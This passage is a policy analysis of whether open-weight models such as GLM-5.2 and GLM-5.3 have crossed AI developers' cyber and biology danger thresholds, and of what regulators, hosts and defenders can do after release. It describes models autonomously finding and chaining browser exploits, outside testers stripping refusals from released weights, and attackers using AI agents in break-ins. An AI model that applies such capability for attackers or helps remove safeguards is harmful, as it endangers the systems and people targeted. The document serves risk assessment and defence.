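No government institute appears to have declared that an open-weight model has crossed a developer's danger threshold. In its summary of the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI names the American models that GLM-5.2 resembles but does not rate it against any company's policy. People who claim a crossing usually infer it from such a comparison. They reason that OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber and GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking, so GLM-5.2 must be High too.

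This parity inference assumes that the closed model really has the ability the threshold describes, and that two models with similar scores are similar in that ability. The effect of doubting both assumptions can be written as

P = qr + (1 − q)s

where P is the probability that the open-weight model has crossed the threshold and q is the probability that the closed model has. If the closed model has crossed, the open-weight model has too with probability r. If the closed model has not, the open-weight model has crossed anyway with probability s.

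If q is 60%, r is 80% and s is 10%, then P is 52%. If perfect tests showed that the two models were equal, r would be 100% and s would be zero, but P would rise only to 60%, the same as q. Showing that two models are equal therefore cannot make the open model's rating more certain than the closed model's.

OpenAI has used similar reasoning to argue that gpt-oss was below its High threshold. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, and Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, even after training for misuse, did no better than o3 overall. This comparison was a large part of OpenAI's case. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should reject another comparison between models only if it relies on a doubtful rating or an unsuitable test.

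A closed model may be far above the threshold, so an open-weight model could score much lower and still have crossed the threshold. Although equal scores are some evidence of a crossing, a lower score for the open-weight model does not rule one out.

### GLM-5.2 and a precautionary rating

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution, so a model that matches it has not thereby been shown to be High.

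People who make the inference can instead draw a weaker conclusion. If OpenAI could not rule out High ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and GLM-5.2 does equally well on the same tests, those tests cannot rule it out in GLM-5.2 either. OpenAI considered that doubt enough reason to add safeguards, so by its standard GLM-5.2 would have needed strong safeguards before its release.

Even the weaker conclusion may not follow, because OpenAI's doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex may have concerned something GLM-5.2 does worse. UK AISI reports that the two models match only on its short tasks. On The Last Ones, a long attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got no further than the older Opus 4.5. If OpenAI was worried mainly about long, unattended attacks, parity on short tasks does not show that GLM-5.2 warrants the same worry.

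GLM-5.2's rating as tested hardly depends on whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a long plan, since automating a whole operation requires both abilities. The cause matters more for predicting what attackers could do with the model, because a better scaffold might help it keep to a plan but is less likely to supply a missing skill.

GLM-5.2 also showed little evidence of OpenAI's other example of High capability, automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. It never ran code of its own choosing on ExploitBench. Its match with Opus 4.6 is further evidence of general hacking skill, but doesn't imply a rating because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The tests therefore don't establish whether GLM-5.2 is High, and the comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex is a reason for caution.

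### GLM-5.3 and a model with no rating

Claude Mythos Preview has shown more ability than GPT-5.3-Codex at building exploits, but it has no cyber rating, so matching it would not give GLM-5.3 one. Kumari says Anthropic argues that GLM-5.3 has crossed an important threshold, but "threshold" here can only have its everyday meaning.

Comparisons with closed models leave it uncertain whether GLM-5.3 meets OpenAI's High threshold. The inference requires that GPT-5.5 was High, that Mythos Preview was at least as capable as GPT-5.5, and that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos Preview. UK AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and OpenAI was treating its leading models as High by then. If each of the three claims had an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 51%.

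It is better to compare GLM-5.3 directly with OpenAI's definition. In one Anthropic experiment, the model worked over the course of a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Kumari reports that it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. Anthropic's researchers also describe a browser exploit by the model that could read any file on a computer when its user visited a malicious page. They also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices.

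These results come much closer to OpenAI's definition than a high score on known flaws does, because the model did most of the work in both finding and exploiting the flaws. They are the best evidence that an open-weight model has reached High, and they do not depend on how anyone rated Mythos Preview. The researchers reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainer, so someone outside Anthropic can check that they are real.

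One successful experiment does not show how often GLM-5.3 would succeed. It would help to know how many similar sessions failed, and whether someone with less experience could get the same result.

GLM-5.3's weakness in long attacks does not rule out its having reached High. Its results in Irregular's scenarios are a good reason to think it hasn't caught up with GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, a level above High. OpenAI also gives automated operations and automated exploitation as alternative examples of High, so a model could qualify through its exploits even if it failed most long attacks.

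The case that other open-weight models have crossed a threshold is weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's internal test of exploiting compiled programs, while GLM-5.3 scored 4%.

### How equal scores can mislead

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's test, but in A Security's test on web applications it found a larger share of the planted flaws per run than any other model, open or closed. Inferring from parity would put it level with leading closed models on the web test and far below them on Anthropic's. Choosing only favorable tests can make almost any model look level with an impressive one. For example, Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. But CyberGym measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, only part of what OpenAI's definition describes.

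The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a security benchmark whose final stage includes writing a query and a detection rule. The table shows median scores on two stages, first with the benchmark's own metrics and then with the paper's replacements.

| Stage | Metric | Open-weight | Closed |
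|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Original | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| C1 | Replacement | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| C3 | Original | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| C3 | Replacement | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The open-weight models led on both stages under the original metrics and trailed on both under the new ones. The best open-weight model and the best closed model were within 0.04 of each other on every new metric, and the paper cautions against ranking them on so small a difference. The benchmark tests defensive work, so it reveals little about the High threshold itself, but it shows that a lead can depend on how the tester awards points. Scoring choices affect tests of complete exploits less, because the attack either takes control of the program or fails.

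Another explanation for misleading parity is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's collected answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. Kimi K3 could have learned Claude's programming skills and general knowledge without its ability to attack software.

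The accusation is unproven, and the scores would look much the same if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 less on hacking. But if The Decoder is right, overall parity with a closed model is poor evidence of parity in dangerous abilities, because safeguards keep those abilities in particular out of a distilled model's training data.

This objection is much weaker for GLM-5.3, which did well on exploits. Anthropic let only selected partners use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably had little chance to train on its attacks. In any case, a new working exploit is evidence of ability wherever the model learned the skill.

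### Ability and real-world harm

Two equally capable models may not cause equal harm, and Google's and OpenAI's thresholds refer to harm as well as ability. Even if GLM-5.3 writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview, it therefore may not have crossed a threshold. Besides exploits, attackers need targets, access and a way to make money, and test scores do not measure how much the model helps with those.

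But the same ability may help attackers more when anyone can download it. Kumari points out that some of the American models CAISI compared with GLM-5.3 were available only to vetted users. The four-month lag CAISI found is therefore partly a lag behind models that most criminals cannot use. For a criminal without access to those models, GLM-5.3 may be the best hacking model available.

Real attacks also provide some evidence. Saxe notes that Anthropic has documented attackers using AI agents across several stages of a break-in, including in what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic reported that campaign before it released Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched on short tasks. Comparing GLM-5.2 with the models those attackers used would rely on what people did with a model rather than on a company's rating, which may have been precautionary.

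This answers the objection better than another benchmark would. It indicates that GLM-5.2 would likely be useful to attackers, but it does not establish harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe.

### Biology and chemistry

Closed models raised similar concerns in biology earlier than in cyber. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July. Neither company claimed proof that its model would let a novice make a biological weapon, so these ratings have the same weakness as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

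In CAISI's tests on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4, and DeepSeek V3.1, also open-weight, roughly equalled it. But GPQA covers several sciences and was not designed to measure help with weapons. Someone can answer hard biology questions and still be unable to fix a failed laboratory procedure.

In OpenAI's more relevant tests, the altered version of gpt-oss scored near o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold. At least one Chinese model was usually not far behind. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with Perplexity Deep Research, a research service apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much browsing and further work could add to an open-weight model. They gave more weight to the harm a release would add than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

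So in the summer of 2025 the best open-weight models were probably not far below the High threshold in biology. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 had caught up overall with GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap also applied to dangerous biological capabilities, an open-weight model would have matched ChatGPT Agent by July 2026.

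An open-weight model that matches a closed model on other tests may not match it in helping with biological weapons. UK AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities, and CAISI's overall score for GLM-5.2 includes no test of help with biological weapons. If closed models refuse dangerous biology questions, a model distilled from their answers could also match them in ordinary science and still know less about weapons.

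*BioStudyBench* (2026) compares open and closed models on ordinary biomedical research. It uses 25 tasks based on studies published after the models' training data ended, and checks whether an agent's answer agrees with the published one. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tasks each passed, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | Type | Without the study's data | With data and tools |
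|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 51% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 24% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 27% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 25% | 76% |

GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, but with data and tools it failed about three and a half times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The gap was also large without them. On average, closed models passed 89% of the tasks with data and tools, and open-weight models passed 70%.

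These results are evidence that GLM-5.3 does not match the closed models of September 2026. They do not show that it is below High in biology, because the closed models that first raised that concern were more than a year older. A fairer test would compare GLM-5.3, with its refusals removed, with ChatGPT Agent or Opus 4 on practical laboratory knowledge. SecureBio publishes tests of this kind, including one on virology and one for agents. It reports that frontier models have surpassed its human-expert baselines, but their scores do not establish how GLM-5.3 would perform.

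Matching scores are weaker evidence of a crossing in biology than in cyber, because someone who cannot do the laboratory work may fail even with good advice about a virus. But testers cannot safely check whether a model helps someone make a weapon, so stronger evidence may never be available.

There is little evidence on chemistry besides the Shanghai AI Laboratory's inconclusive early-warning result, because OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss covered only biology and cyber. In either field, the comparisons show at most that a strong open-weight model might have reached High. That possibility would be enough to call for stronger protections under the standard Anthropic and OpenAI applied to their own models in 2025.

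### Projecting from the lag

Some forecasts apply the parity inference to open-weight models that do not exist yet. If open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, forecasters can estimate roughly when each new ability in a closed model will appear in one that anyone can download. The table applies UK AISI's range to three closed models.

| Closed model | Release or announcement | Four to seven months later | Open-weight match so far |
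|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High in cyber | February 2026 | June to September 2026 | GLM-5.2 in June, on short tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, unrated | April 2026 | August to November 2026 | GLM-5.3 in August, on building exploits |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | None |

UK AISI's lag estimate successfully predicted GLM-5.3, at least for exploits. UK AISI published the estimate in July, and GLM-5.3 came out a month later, at the early end of the range for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 does not count as a successful prediction because UK AISI used it to calculate the lag.

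UK AISI's warning that its results were "not predictive" of later jumps also applies to the projection for Astra. Testers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, so the July figure contained no information about how hard later abilities would be to copy. GLM-5.3 has since repeated much of the jump to Mythos Preview in building exploits, but another model may not repeat the jump to Astra on the same schedule.

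The later end of the range is more likely than January for an ability like Astra's. To match it, an open-weight model would have to carry out long attacks as well as build exploits, and open-weight models have been further behind on long attacks. If the gap grew to nine months, as some expect, the date would move to June 2027.

Defenders still have reason to prepare for January. UK AISI regards the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers have something similar. Preparing for January means spending some money early if the model arrives in June, but if defenders prepare for June and it arrives in January, attackers could have five months with it before the defenses are ready.

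## What a finding can trigger after release

When CAISI reported on September 17, 2026, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, the weights had been public for about three weeks. Neither Z.ai nor any government could retrieve the copies people had already made. They could still restrict new downloads, refuse to serve or buy the model, penalize its developer and strengthen the defenses of likely targets. Most of these measures affect people who obey the law, so they do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy.

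### GLM-5.3 from warning to consequences

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on access to GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Z.ai announces the model and holds back the weights | Only selected security partners can use it |
| August 19 | Z.ai opens its hosted service to developers | Customers can use it through Z.ai |
| August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights | Anyone can download it |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment | None |
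| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its tests | None |
| October 30 | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its tests | None |
| November 20 | Two committees of the US House of Representatives cite the American findings | None, but they recommend restrictions on Chinese models |

The hosted service opened only five days after the announcement, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代*. Sources differ slightly on when the weights were released. The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* gives August 28, the date Z.ai had promised, while the Italian site noze's *GLM-5.3* gives August 25.

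When Z.ai announced the two-week delay, it also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release, according to Axios. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's count, the company's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects by then.

The delay probably helped defenders more than it improved the model's safeguards. Outside testers later got past the model's refusals easily, and anyone with the weights could remove them. But two weeks is a short time to repair software. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details.

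### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some of the clearest legal powers over an open-weight model itself. Under Article 2, it applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere. The Act's introduction lists direct download as one way to place a model on the market. Z.ai is therefore not exempt simply because it is Chinese or gives the weights away.

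Article 53 exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the license lets people freely use, change and share the model, so GLM-5.3 may not qualify. Its license is close to the permissive MIT license, but noze's *GLM-5.3* notes an exception for companies above $10 billion. IlSoftware.it says the condition is a security review by Z.ai for hosting companies whose revenue exceeds a set level.

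The exemption disappears if a model poses "systemic risk". Article 55 then requires its developer to test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND

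where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. IlSoftware.it puts N at about 40 billion for GLM-5.3. Z.ai would then have needed about 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, not counting the extra training that improved the model's hacking. (Sources disagree about the model's total size. IlSoftware.it gives 744 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. The estimate depends only on the parameters in use.)

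GLM-5.3 could therefore be above or below the line. The Commission can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include the model's abilities and reach. Outside test results could support such a decision. But the Act defines the relevant abilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. That standard rises as those models improve, so Z.ai could argue that its model was four months behind.

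The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

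For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply and recall as getting a system back from its users or disabling it. Withdrawing GLM-5.3 could mean that Z.ai removes the files from Hugging Face and stops offering the model in the EU. To recall it, Z.ai would have to reach users it cannot identify, whose computers it cannot control. European businesses might delete their copies if regulators told them to, but a ransomware group would not.

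There is no public sign that the Commission has used these powers against GLM-5.3. The powers were less than four weeks old when the model's weights were released. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but the order applied to DeepSeek's own service, and the weights stayed available.

### American findings and American powers

CAISI cannot ban a model. Its parent agency, NIST, sets standards and makes measurements but does not regulate, so another part of government has to act on CAISI's findings. The Commerce Department had already put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies but does not stop Americans from downloading what those companies publish.

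The US government's main action against a developer of open-weight models has been to stop buying its products. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that a Pentagon agency began blocking access to DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and that the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also barred it from government devices. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told all civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had.

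The order became public only on October 19. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says the secretary signed it on July 24 under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to June 26. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses must look for such products and report any they find within three business days.

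IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists the stated reasons for the ban as Chinese access to data on DeepSeek's servers, flaws in its iPhone app, and the possibility that the models contain malware. The first two would not apply to an agency running the weights on its own computers. None of the three depends on how well a model can hack, so a model far below every danger threshold could still face a similar ban.

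The order names no Chinese AI developer other than DeepSeek, so it did not remove Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from government systems. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, named Z.ai and five other companies in a warning about distillation. The warning was about how the companies had trained their models and did not ban anything.

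The Commerce Department has a broader power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. A ban on a freely downloadable model would be harder to enforce, and opponents might challenge it under a law that protects trade in informational materials.

The US government can also try to slow development of the next model. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on Chinese companies' use of rented American chips abroad. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that chip suppliers will need permission to sell to data centers that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power, roughly that of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The limits could hinder the training of a successor to GLM-5.3, but they do nothing about GLM-5.3 itself,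 and changing an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. Removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals took 2,200 processor hours, which 330 chips running at similar speeds could complete in under seven hours.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

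Neither law exempts foreign developers, but both apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. On the estimate above, Z.ai would have needed over 400 trillion tokens to reach that level, which is very unlikely. The laws' main duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

These laws could therefore exclude an open-weight model that is as good at hacking as a closed model they cover. Legislators chose computing power because it can be measured before anyone tests a model, but it is a poor substitute for a test when post-training can improve a model's hacking so much. Even for models they cover, the laws mainly require disclosure. The public would learn more about GLM-5.3, but neither state would gain a way to take back its weights.

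### The House report

The most direct political response to the findings came on November 20, 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months studying how American companies use these models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. Their chairmen cite NIST's finding about GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's comparison of it with Claude Mythos Preview. They conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail by a safe margin in cybersecurity.

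*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight program, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other components inside a product. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and prevent federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

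None of this is law. The committees can hold hearings and promote bills, but Congress or the executive branch would have to adopt the recommendations. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it and similar equipment. The comparison fits a company that builds its product on a Chinese model and later has to switch. A list of the product's components would help in that case, because a model can be renamed and built into something else. Cursor, for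 example, built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

It works badly against attacks because a phone company can't remove GLM-5.3 from a criminal's computer the way it can remove a Huawei antenna from its own network. In the chairmen's own example from South Korea, an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule against banks using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker from using it.

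Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, praises the proposal for an American alternative but finds the committees' account of the security risks vague. He notes that any AI system, from any country, could have hidden problems. An American alternative would reduce companies' dependence on China, but if it were as capable as GLM-5.3 and as easy to alter, it would also give attackers another model to choose from. The proposal therefore needs not only money and computing power but also a rule about what the American program may publish.

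### Chinese rules and open release

China's government is the only one with direct authority over Z.ai's headquarters and staff. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require some companies that offer services to the Chinese public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules mostly cover what services show the Chinese public. They set no cyber threshold for publishing weights, so a finding like CAISI's has no obvious effect under them.

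China's national policy has favored open release. The House committees quote an instruction from its State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposes restrictions, future models might stay closed, whether for safety, security or commercial advantage, but GLM-5.3 would still be in circulation.

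The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November addresses the problem more directly because it covers the release of weights. But it has no legal force, and it came nearly three months too late to apply to GLM-5.3.

### Hosts and customers

Hugging Face, which distributes *GLM-5.3*, can remove a model from its site without waiting for a government. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. People who had already downloaded the model could keep it, and other sites could still offer it.

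Removing GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face would have the most effect in the first hours, before other people had copied the files. Later removal would still make the model harder to find and might discourage casual misuse. It would also take the model away from security teams that use Hugging Face as a trusted source, and could push them toward tampered copies.

Companies that run models for customers have more control, because they can refuse particular requests without removing the model for everyone. Many people will need these companies to use GLM-5.3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* lists a minimum of 217 gigabytes to run the model, which is more than most personal computers can provide. The security review in Z.ai's license could also give Z.ai some influence over the largest hosting companies.

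Hosted use of open-weight models is large. Uren reports that 60% of the tokens requested from the United States in August on OpenRouter, an American service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. Serious criminal groups can still avoid the hosts' controls by renting processors and running a model themselves.

Customers can also stop using a model. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. DoorDash instead described treating model output as untrusted, using overlapping safeguards, and checking model files against cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that a company has the file it meant to download, but it doesn't show that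 the original model was safe.

### What defenders can do with the lag

Stronger defenses are the only response that works against private copies, and UK AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to build them. Selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

The argument has three weaknesses. Only organizations with access to the closed model get the full benefit. Flaws also remain on each system until its operator installs the update, so a hospital that updates once a year gains little from a four-month head start. Finally, defenders have limited time to prepare, while attackers can use a released model for as long as the weaknesses remain.

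In December 2026, after OpenAI's Astra models broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security reports that he thought the newest models could perhaps already break into some British company networks on their own, though he did not claim they could reliably beat a well-defended one.

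His advice was to:

- disconnect systems from the internet where possible, and keep track of the rest
- install security updates within hours instead of days
- watch continuously for break-ins, and plan how to isolate and recover affected systems
- replace exposed systems that nobody can update or monitor
- use passkeys or multi-factor authentication, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups

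The tests of GLM-5.3 help explain the urgency of installing updates. An update can reveal to attackers which flaw it repairs. With some help from an expert, GLM-5.3-Flash turned public flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. If attackers can do that regularly, a company that waits a week to update may be exposed for most of that week. But installing updates within hours can break other software, and many organizations lack the staff to work that fast. For them, taking old systems off the internet may be a more realistic first step.

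This advice is useful even if GLM-5.3 is below OpenAI's High threshold, because good backups also help against ordinary hackers.

### The case for acting before release

The main argument for testing earlier is that a developer has far more choices before it publishes the weights. It can retrain the model, remove some abilities, offer only a monitored service, or cancel the release. None of those steps affects copies already downloaded. If a delay proves mistaken, the developer loses time and its users miss some benefits, but the developer can end the delay at any time.

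GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how long a useful delay might be. CAISI published its assessment 34 days after Z.ai announced the model. If CAISI had needed the same time with early access, Z.ai would have had to hold the weights for about three weeks longer than it did. That seems a short wait for an independent assessment before an irreversible decision. A partial test can be faster (the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came a week after that model's launch), but it may miss whole kinds of attack.

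Supporters of open release reply that delaying a release can also harm people. Z.ai argued that defenders need open tools because attackers can already reach the software that defenders protect. Axios reports that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models blocked its requests. A security team in that position cannot always wait for a company to approve its account. AISI also lists benefits that come directly from the developer giving up control, such as private use and a model that the developer cannot later change or discontinue.

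They can also argue that one company's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model. That is often true, but it was a weak defense of GLM-5.3 in August, when no other open-weight model was known to be close to it at building exploits. The argument would be stronger for the next model at the same level.

Their best argument is that a ban imposed after release could take GLM-5.3 away from law-abiding security teams and leave it with criminals. That is a good reason for regulators to be cautious about withdrawing a model, but it also makes the decision before release more important, because only that decision affects both groups equally.

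Early testing still needs a tester both sides trust and a result that would stop the release. Chinese developers may be unwilling to give unreleased weights to an American agency, especially one instructed to compare Chinese models with American ones. DeepSeek's use of Concordia AI suggests that developers could use an outside tester instead, provided the tester can publish its findings and the developer waits for them before releasing the model. Z.ai has published a framework for when to suspend a release. The company could apply that framework to its next model before uploading the files, and let an outside tester check the rating.
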